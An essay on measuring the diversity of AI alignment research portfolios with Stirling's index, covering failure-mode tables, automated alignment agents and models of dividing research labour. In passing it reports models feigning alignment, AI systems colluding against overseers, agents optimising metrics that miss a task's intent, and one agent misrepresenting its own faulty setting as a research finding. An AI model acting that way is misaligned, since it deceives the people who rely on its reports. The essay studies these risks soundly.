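Arb Research also gives many agendas codes that could serve as disparity attributes. It records the general approach, such as engineering or cognitive, and the "target case", meaning how difficult the researchers assume alignment will be. It codes weak-to-strong generalization as "engineering" and "average case", and unlearning as "cognitive / engineering" and "pessimistic". The codes are best guesses by people who are not specialists in most of these areas, but they are ready to use.

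A third code is the failure the work is meant to prevent. According to the website's page on *Orthodox Problems*, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 address corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown). This code is useful for finding gaps but can mislead a funder who wants backups. If both problems need solving, success on one does not make up for failure on the other. Two agendas that attack the same problem on different assumptions are better backups for each other, although they would have the same code.

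Assumptions are therefore a better guide to which agendas would fail together. Arb Research lists many assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, that they learn roughly human concepts, and that alignment is easier than the capabilities that matter. An agenda that expects deception could still work if the first assumption is false. But somebody has to work out these assumptions, because papers seldom state them all.

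Another attribute is how far a bet depends on present neural networks. Arb Research includes an agenda whose supporters warn that tools for reading and steering models would not transfer to very different hardware. If they are right, one change in technology could undermine much of interpretability at once. The attribute needs more than two values because a bet can depend on present neural networks only in part. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, keeps neural networks but abandons the usual way of training them.

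Bets also differ in whose judgement they rely on. RLHF needs people who can recognise a good answer, and debate needs people who can pick the right side after hearing the arguments. "Guaranteed-safe AI" requires a quantitative guarantee that an output meets a formal specification. No one then has to judge each output, but someone still has to decide whether the specification is right.

Method is the easiest attribute to code because papers describe their methods, but it deserves the least weight. RLHF and debate are very different methods, but both fail if people can't tell good work from bad.

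### Which techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2026, first posted 2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques to see whether the same conditions would make them fail. They were concerned with "defence in depth", the practice of stacking several protections so that one can work when another fails. If ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

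RLHF, debate, weak-to-strong generalization and Scientist AI are four of the seven. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI as the rater, as constitutional AI does. Representation engineering finds a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty and alters them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, trains the systems on the combined result, and repeats.

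Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They chose seven:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
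- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

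| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
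| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

They filled in the table by reasoning from published work and ran no experiments. For instance, they judged RLHF vulnerable to extreme capability because raters can reward true statements only if they can tell which ones are true. Debate is meant to help with this, but they doubted that a human could judge a debate between vastly superior minds, just as a gorilla could not judge one between humans.

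The three cheapest ways of training a model with feedback share almost all their failure modes. The two expensive techniques avoid most of these failures, and only Scientist AI avoids the problem of generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the cheap techniques is risky, and that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, because each can work where the other fails. Combining techniques helps against deception or collusion, but an expensive technique remains expensive when a cheap one is added.

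The table suits Stirling's method because each column can serve as a disparity attribute. Unlike fuel or plant size, these attributes already concern joint failure. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, so their disparity is zero. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, so the three techniques count as barely more than one, even though they have separate literatures.

However, a funder should leave out the cost column, because cost belongs in the performance score. Counting differences across the remaining six columns can also mislead when two techniques share strengths. Representation engineering and iterated amplification differ on only one of the six, so a simple count would treat them as near-duplicates, but they match mainly because both withstand the same four conditions.

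Some entries in the table are also doubtful. Dung and Mai say in their text that the AI systems in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but in their table they mark the technique as having neither failure mode. If the table followed the text, RLAIF and iterated amplification would differ in three of the six columns instead of five. They also call capability a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text but mark it "unclear" in the table. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and a funder would want several experts to fill in the table independently before relying on it.

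The table also covers only part of the field. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, although evaluations alone account for about a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's review. Extending the table to all 74 agendas would require new failure modes as well as new rows. For example, an evaluation does not make a model safe by itself, so the table would have to include the possibility that developers ignore a bad result.

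### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied three measures of diversity, including Stirling's, to AI papers from a large preprint archive. They worried about lock-in to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large datasets. They used software to sort the abstracts into topics, kept 557 topics, and treated two topics as more alike if they often appeared in the same papers.

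Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, leaving the field more diverse in 2020 than in 2012. A measure that ignored disparity followed almost the same path. Klinger and his colleagues saw a tendency towards narrowing, but a plateau is weaker evidence of narrowing than a fall would be.

Their evidence about companies is more worrying, though also mixed. In equal-sized samples of papers from after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. When they compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published, companies had lower Stirling diversity in all three versions of the calculation, but the gap was statistically significant in only one.

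Klinger and colleagues also point out that every organisation can broaden its own research without broadening the field, if they all take up the same topics. This could easily happen in alignment research, where several companies work on iterative alignment. But their data cover AI research in general and end in August 2020, so they cannot show whether alignment research has narrowed since then.

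### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents now do some alignment research, which could narrow the field in a new way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). In August 2026 they reported that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the humans could not refine their ideas after testing them.

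Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the same literature survey, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others. Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one earlier paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The dominant method varied from one failure to another, so the agents were not simply defaulting to one method.

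Chen and his colleagues also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and calculated the Shannon index as a fraction of its maximum. This fraction stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. With eight families, 0.5 is equivalent to about three equally common ones, though the figure depends on how finely they divided the methods. The agents' results kept improving as the range of methods shrank, and runs that explored more broadly did not do better.

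This is good evidence that the agents converged, but not that AI caused it. Human teams with the same survey, scoreboard and half an hour of training time might converge too. The shared forum gave agents a reason to copy whatever was working, and it seems to have helped them. In one run without the forum, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23 per cent.

An AI judge rated the agents' ideas at least as original as the researchers'. The agents' winning methods received novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge considered novel enough, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a broader test of behaviour, the novel method was much better for power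 seeking but worse for sycophancy. A funder can therefore ask agents for unusual ideas, apparently without losing much performance, but novelty doesn't guarantee that the ideas are good.

The more serious danger is that many agents will make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A post version of the paper explains that errors will be correlated because agents share weights, training and data, and because their results share assumptions and methods. Human researchers have common biases too, but if copies of one model pursue twenty bets, a blind spot in that model could affect all twenty, however different the bets seem. When measuring the disparity between bets, a funder could include which model does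 the research, and give some bets to people or to a different model.

Agents may also change which bets receive attention. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. A November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

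Neither test measured diversity or concerned alignment, but they suggest that agents will help most with bets whose progress a computer can score. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers, so the temptation to favour such bets will be strong. Scores can mislead even for these bets. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies in which the measures that agents optimised often failed to capture the intent of the task.

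Cheap agents also make paper counts a worse basis for calculating shares. This one project produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper, which is more than twice the 772 outputs in Arb Research's list for a whole year. A funder who counted them all would conclude that most alignment research consisted of small training experiments on ten known failures. Counting only human researchers would leave out the agents' work. Measuring computing power would include the agents, but it would give almost no weight to theorists, who use very little of it.

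## Calculating the diversity of a set of alignment bets

No published study seems to have applied Stirling's measure to alignment research. The closest work, by Klinger and colleagues, covers AI research in general. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies co-authorship, but groups that never write together may still depend on the same assumption. The calculation below therefore starts from assumptions. Its shares and codings are invented to illustrate the method, so the result does not estimate the field's actual diversity.

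### Four bets and six assumptions

Suppose a field consists of four research bets: human feedback, AI feedback, interpretability and mathematical foundations. The last is a search for a theory of how to build a safe system. A funder lists six assumptions and marks which bets rely on each.

| Assumption | Human feedback | AI feedback | Interpretability | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human judgement is reliable | Yes | No | No | No |
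| 2. Reward shapes a model's goals as intended | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3. People can read models' internals | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Present architectures persist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. AI judges are trustworthy | No | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Theory arrives in time | No | No | No | Yes |

The disparity between two bets is the fraction of the six assumptions on which they differ. Human and AI feedback differ on assumptions 1 and 5, so their disparity is 2/6, or 0.33. Interpretability is 0.5 away from each of the other bets, and foundations is 0.67 away from either kind of feedback. If human and AI feedback each have 40 per cent of the field's resources, interpretability has 15 and foundations has 5, then

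D = 0.33 × 0.16 + 0.5 × (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.0075) + 0.67 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.144

The funder thinks AI feedback gets too much funding and considers moving ten percentage points of the total elsewhere. D rises to 0.174 if they go to foundations and to 0.157 if they go to interpretability.

This coding allows a quicker calculation that gives the same numbers and also explains them. Let L be the share of the portfolio that relies on a given assumption. Two bets differ on that assumption if only one of them relies on it, and the products of shares for all such pairs add up to L(1 − L). D is therefore the average of L(1 − L) over the six assumptions.

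| Assumption | Share relying on it now | After moving 10 points to foundations | After moving 10 points to interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human judgement | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2. Reward | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 3. Readable internals | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| 4. Present architectures | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 5. AI judges | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 6. Theory in time | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| **D** | **0.144** | **0.174** | **0.157** |

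Moving ten points to foundations increases diversity the most because of assumptions 4 and 6. Almost all of the current portfolio relies on assumption 4 and almost none on assumption 6, so L(1 − L) is only 0.0475 for each. The move raises both values to 0.1275.

These numbers are sensitive to single entries in the coding. One could argue that AI feedback also relies on human judgement, because someone has to write the principles that an AI judge applies and check that it applies them properly. Changing that one entry to "yes" lowers the original D from 0.144 to 0.130.

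### Two funders, two rankings

A second funder objects to two assumptions on the list. She expects present architectures to last for as long as matters, so she doesn't think assumption 4 separates the bets. She also thinks the timing of theory affects how well the foundations bet will perform, so it should lower that bet's performance score instead of counting as a difference. She drops both assumptions and calculates disparities from the other four.

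| | Six assumptions | Without 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| 10 points to foundations | 0.174 | 0.197 |
| 10 points to interpretability | 0.157 | 0.212 |

The order of the two moves reverses. Values cannot be compared across the columns, because one averages over six assumptions and the other over four. Both funders' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about which differences count, which is what Stirling means by a perspective. More data about shares would not settle this. The calculation does show which assumptions they need to discuss. If the second funder had dropped either architectures or timing alone, foundations would still have come out slightly ahead, at 0.183 against 0.179, so the funders need to discuss both but can leave the other four assumptions alone.

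Each move raises D on both lists, so both funders can agree that AI feedback has too large a share if they want diversity.

The second funder's ranking has a weakness, however. On her list, foundations relies on none of the assumptions, yet the formula puts it only 0.25 away from interpretability because neither bet relies on assumptions 1, 2 or 5. Foundations ought to be a better backup because it shares no weakness with the other bets. The distance van Dam used for words avoids this problem by counting only features that at least one of the two options has. With that distance, foundations comes out ahead on her list too, at 0.313 against 0.303. A funder who wants protection against failure should probably prefer this distance, since two bets cannot fail together through an assumption that neither relies on.

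The choice of list also affects how much performance a funder would give up for diversity. Suppose AI feedback has a higher performance score than foundations. With the original distances, the first funder should still move the ten points if her diversity weight δ is more than 3.3 times the gap between the scores. For the second funder, δ has to be more than 20 times the gap. Two funders who agree about performance and the value of diversity could therefore make opposite decisions.

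### What D misses

L(1 − L) is the same when 5 per cent of the portfolio relies on an assumption as when 95 per cent does. In the example, the assumptions about present architectures and the timely arrival of theory therefore contribute equally to D, although nearly the whole field would be ruined if the first failed and only a twentieth of it if the second did. The columns of shares are more useful here than the index beneath them because they show that moving money to interpretability does not reduce the field's largest exposure.

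As with van Dam's sets of words, D can also have the same value whether all the bets share one assumption or different pairs of bets share different assumptions. Suppose three bets of equal size rely on three assumptions each, and each assumption fails independently with a chance of 0.2. A bet works only if all three of its assumptions hold, so it works with a chance of 0.8³ = 0.512 and fails with a chance of 0.488.

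If the bets share nothing, all three fail with a chance of 0.488³, or 0.116. If they all share one assumption, there is a 0.2 chance that it fails and takes everything with it. If it holds, each bet still depends on two assumptions of its own and fails with a chance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36³ = 0.237

If each pair shares a different assumption, there are six assumptions altogether. The chance that at least one bet works is found by adding the chances for single bets, subtracting those for pairs and adding back the chance for all three:

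3 × 0.8³ − 3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶ = 0.815

which leaves a 0.185 chance that all three fail. The table gives D for a fixed list of nine assumptions.

| Arrangement | D | Chance that all three bets fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.222 | 11.6% |
| Each pair shares a different assumption | 0.148 | 18.5% |
| All three share one assumption | 0.148 | 23.7% |

D correctly ranks the first arrangement above the others. But going from the second to the third adds five percentage points to the risk of total failure and leaves D unchanged. A funder who has already written down the assumptions can calculate the joint risk directly, but her answer will be too low if the assumptions tend to fail together. For example, models that learned to deceive people might make both human judgement and AI judges unreliable.

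### How research differs from electricity supply

The calculation of joint failure does not use shares, because research differs from electricity generation. Stirling's objective includes average performance, Σrp, which makes sense for electricity because outputs add up. If gas supplies 40 per cent of a country's power and wind supplies 15, together they supply 55 per cent. Research results do not add up in this way, since a bet with 40 per cent of the researchers does not deliver 40 per cent of a solution.

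Sometimes a single success is enough. In the example with four bets, if each of the six assumptions has a 0.2 chance of failing, the first three bets all fail 24 per cent of the time, mainly because they all depend on present architectures. Adding the foundations bet cuts the chance of total failure to 5 per cent, even though it has only a twentieth of the resources. Research results can be copied, so everyone could use what this small bet found if it succeeded. An electricity system, by contrast, would collapse if it lost 95 per cent of its supply.

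In other cases the field needs several successes at once. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field's directions as parts of one cycle. Some cover training systems to behave well, and others cover gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly. Success in only one part may be of little use, for example if nobody can verify a well-trained model or if every model fails an excellent test.

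When every bet has to succeed, shared assumptions raise the chance of success. If the three bets above share no assumptions, nine separate assumptions have to hold, so the chance that all three bets work is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. The chance is 21 per cent if all three share one assumption and 26 per cent if each pair shares a different one. A funder who maximised D would therefore choose the portfolio with the lowest chance of success.

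Real portfolios mix the two cases. Suppose safety needs one working way to train a model and one working way to check it, and a funder can support four independent bets that each have an even chance of working. With two bets on each task, the chance of getting both methods is 0.75², or 56 per cent. With all four bets on training, the chance is zero, however different the bets are. It therefore makes sense to divide the research by task first and use D only among bets that could replace one another. Stirling's interaction multipliers are a poor substitute for this step because they work only on pairs of bets.

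Even bets on the same task may not work together. Human feedback, AI feedback and interpretability all fit the way companies now train models, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that debate and iterated amplification assume a different process, in which a model learns its abilities and its alignment together. Those techniques may work better as replacements than as extra layers.

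Much research also has no single endpoint. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) contrast the race for the structure of DNA, where finding the answer a second time was worth little, with synthetic biology, where one group made new DNA bases, another built them into a strand and a third studied the strand's properties. They think the second pattern is more common. Alignment research seems to have some of each. Where bets build on one another, as power stations rarely do, a bet that never produces a safe system may still supply a tool that another one needs.

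### When dividing researchers pays

Research funders have a reason to spread their money that has little to do with disparity, which is that extra people eventually add less and less to a crowded approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked this out for chemists looking for the structure of a molecule. They can use either of two methods, and any answer will be recognisably right or wrong. If n of the N chemists choose the first method, it succeeds with a chance of

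s₁(1 − e^(−kn))

where s₁ is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. The second method has the same formula with s₂ and the remaining N − n chemists. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community wants to maximise the sum of the two chances. At the best split an extra chemist would add equally to either, which gives

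n = (kN + ln s₁ − ln s₂)/2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.02, and the two methods would succeed with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 if staff were unlimited. The best split is 67 researchers on the better method and 33 on the other, which gives a 59 per cent chance of success, compared with 52 per cent if everyone used the better method. The reason to spread researchers across both methods gets stronger as the field grows. With fewer than about 35 researchers, all of them should use the better method, but with 1,000 the best split is 517 to 483.

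The conclusion changes if an approach needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second formula, adding people to an approach brings slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again. If x is the number of people on the approach as a fraction of the number it can usefully absorb, it has 3x² − 2x³ of its full chance of success. Half the necessary staff gives half the full chance, but a quarter gives only 16 per cent of it. If foundations needed a fifth of the field to reach its potential, its 5 per cent share would mostly be wasted. And if the better method can absorb everyone, then under Kitcher's formula everyone should work on it. This is the strongest argument from scale against a portfolio of many tiny bets, and D does not reflect the problem, because it rises smoothly with the share of a small and unusual bet.

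Kitcher mainly asked whether scientists would divide themselves sensibly among methods without being told to. If chemists each pick the method most likely to work, they will all pick the same one. Those who want a prize may serve the community better, since a less promising method with few rivals can offer each of them a better chance of winning. But when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a group instead of a single researcher.

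His assumption that people can tell which bet is right fits alignment badly. Chemists can check a proposed structure for a molecule, but a technique that seems to align a model may only have taught it to look aligned. Even if a portfolio includes the right bet, people may adopt a wrong one that appears to work. This strengthens the case for research on how to check alignment, and for using several protections together instead of waiting to find the best one.

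### The case for concentration

Scale is one reason to concentrate, and time is another. Kitcher also considers two rival theories, one of which is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the true theory the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses the same amount. Dividing the work gives a smaller gain, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its problems and settles the question, which happens with a chance of s. Dividing is better when

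s × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and u₁ is 1. If s is 0.5, dividing is better as long as u₂ is above 0.4. If a deadline cuts s to 0.25, u₂ has to be above 0.8. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has reason to back the leading approach and give less weight to bets that would need decades.

But short timelines also make it harder to recover from a mistake, because the field cannot wait for the favoured approach to fail before training people in the alternatives. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the alternatives could deliver anything before the deadline. Short timelines raise the value of a small team that could produce a usable fallback in two years and lower the value of a programme that needs thirty.

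Tractability, meaning how much progress extra work is likely to bring, matters for the same reason. In the four-bet example, foundations reduced the chance of total failure from 24 to 5 per cent because theory was 80 per cent likely to arrive in time. If that chance is only 10 per cent, total failure is still 21 per cent likely. D is the same in both cases, so only the performance score distinguishes a strong backup from a weak one. A funder who scores speculative bets generously, to be fair to them, will therefore defeat the purpose of the calculation.

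Advocates of weak bets have an incentive to stress how different those bets are. Stirling warned in 2007 that the "apple pie" associations of diversity can help to promote otherwise weak positions. A reasonable test is to ask the advocate two questions that can't be answered by saying "nobody else is doing this": which assumption does the bet avoid, and how would it produce a working technique if that assumption turned out to be false?

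The argument for concentration also depends on how much of the system the decision-maker controls. An electricity planner may control all of it, but most research funders control only a small part of their field. Suppose a new funder adds 10 per cent to the resources of the four-bet field. If she divides her money equally among the bets, the field's D rises from 0.144 to 0.152. If she gives all of it to foundations, D rises to 0.169. She can therefore add more to the field's diversity by funding a single bet than by dividing her money equally, provided that others don't respond by withdrawing from the bet she chose.

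### What models of science add

History offers some support for keeping unpopular bets alive. Kitcher's example is continental drift, which most geologists rejected in the 1920s and 1930s because the forces needed to move continents seemed impossibly large. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it, and the idea turned out to be right. But such cases are easier to remember than the many unpopular theories that were rightly abandoned, so philosophers have tried to study the question with simulations.

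Weisberg and Muldoon placed simulated scientists on a grid of 10,201 research approaches, where two "hills" represented the significant ones. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. In 200 rounds, 400 mavericks explored 90 per cent of the significant approaches, while 400 followers explored only 17 per cent in 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28 per cent after 500 rounds, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also stimulated the followers around them.

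Much of this came from programming errors. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) inspected the code and found, for instance, that scientists who were meant to search independently stood still 98 per cent of the time in unpromising areas. In the corrected version, 200 independent searchers explored 84 per cent of the significant approaches in 200 rounds, compared with 51 per cent for mavericks and 29 per cent for followers. The benefit of adding mavericks to followers came entirely from the mavericks' own discoveries.

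Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes, in which the value of one idea depends on which others a scientist combines it with. Where these dependencies were irregular, copying other people's successes made no difference to the quality of the final results. Where they were smoother, copying could cut the time to a good result from about 1,000 steps to about 250. They concluded that the value of dividing the work depends on features of the landscape that may be unknowable.

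Diversity helps more in later models, but only under certain conditions. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original results to implausible modelling choices and built a model in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found benefits only when the problem was difficult enough. Alignment probably meets that condition, but nobody has measured difficulty in the simulation's precise sense for a real field. All these models also concern how scientists search, not whether their bets would fail together.

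The most robust finding concerns how long diversity should last. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who learn from one another's experiments, and found that they can settle on the worse of two options if early results spread too quickly. Suppose an established approach succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. In ten trials, the new approach has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding four times or fewer. If the whole field sees that result and abandons the new approach, nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If five groups each run ten trials of their own before sharing results, the chance that all five see such a bad result is about one in 8,000.

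Zollman called the solution "transient diversity", because the community keeps several options open for a while and then converges. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated aids to group problem solving work this way, including stubbornness, noisy communication and sparse social networks. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen better solution they knew of could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

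Maintaining diversity indefinitely also has drawbacks. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Stirling's formula does not include time, so a funder has to set the schedule herself. She could give each minority bet enough people and years for a fair trial, and specify beforehand what result would end it. In alignment, a rival technique's apparent success should not be enough to end a bet, since the rival may rest on an assumption that nobody has yet managed to test.
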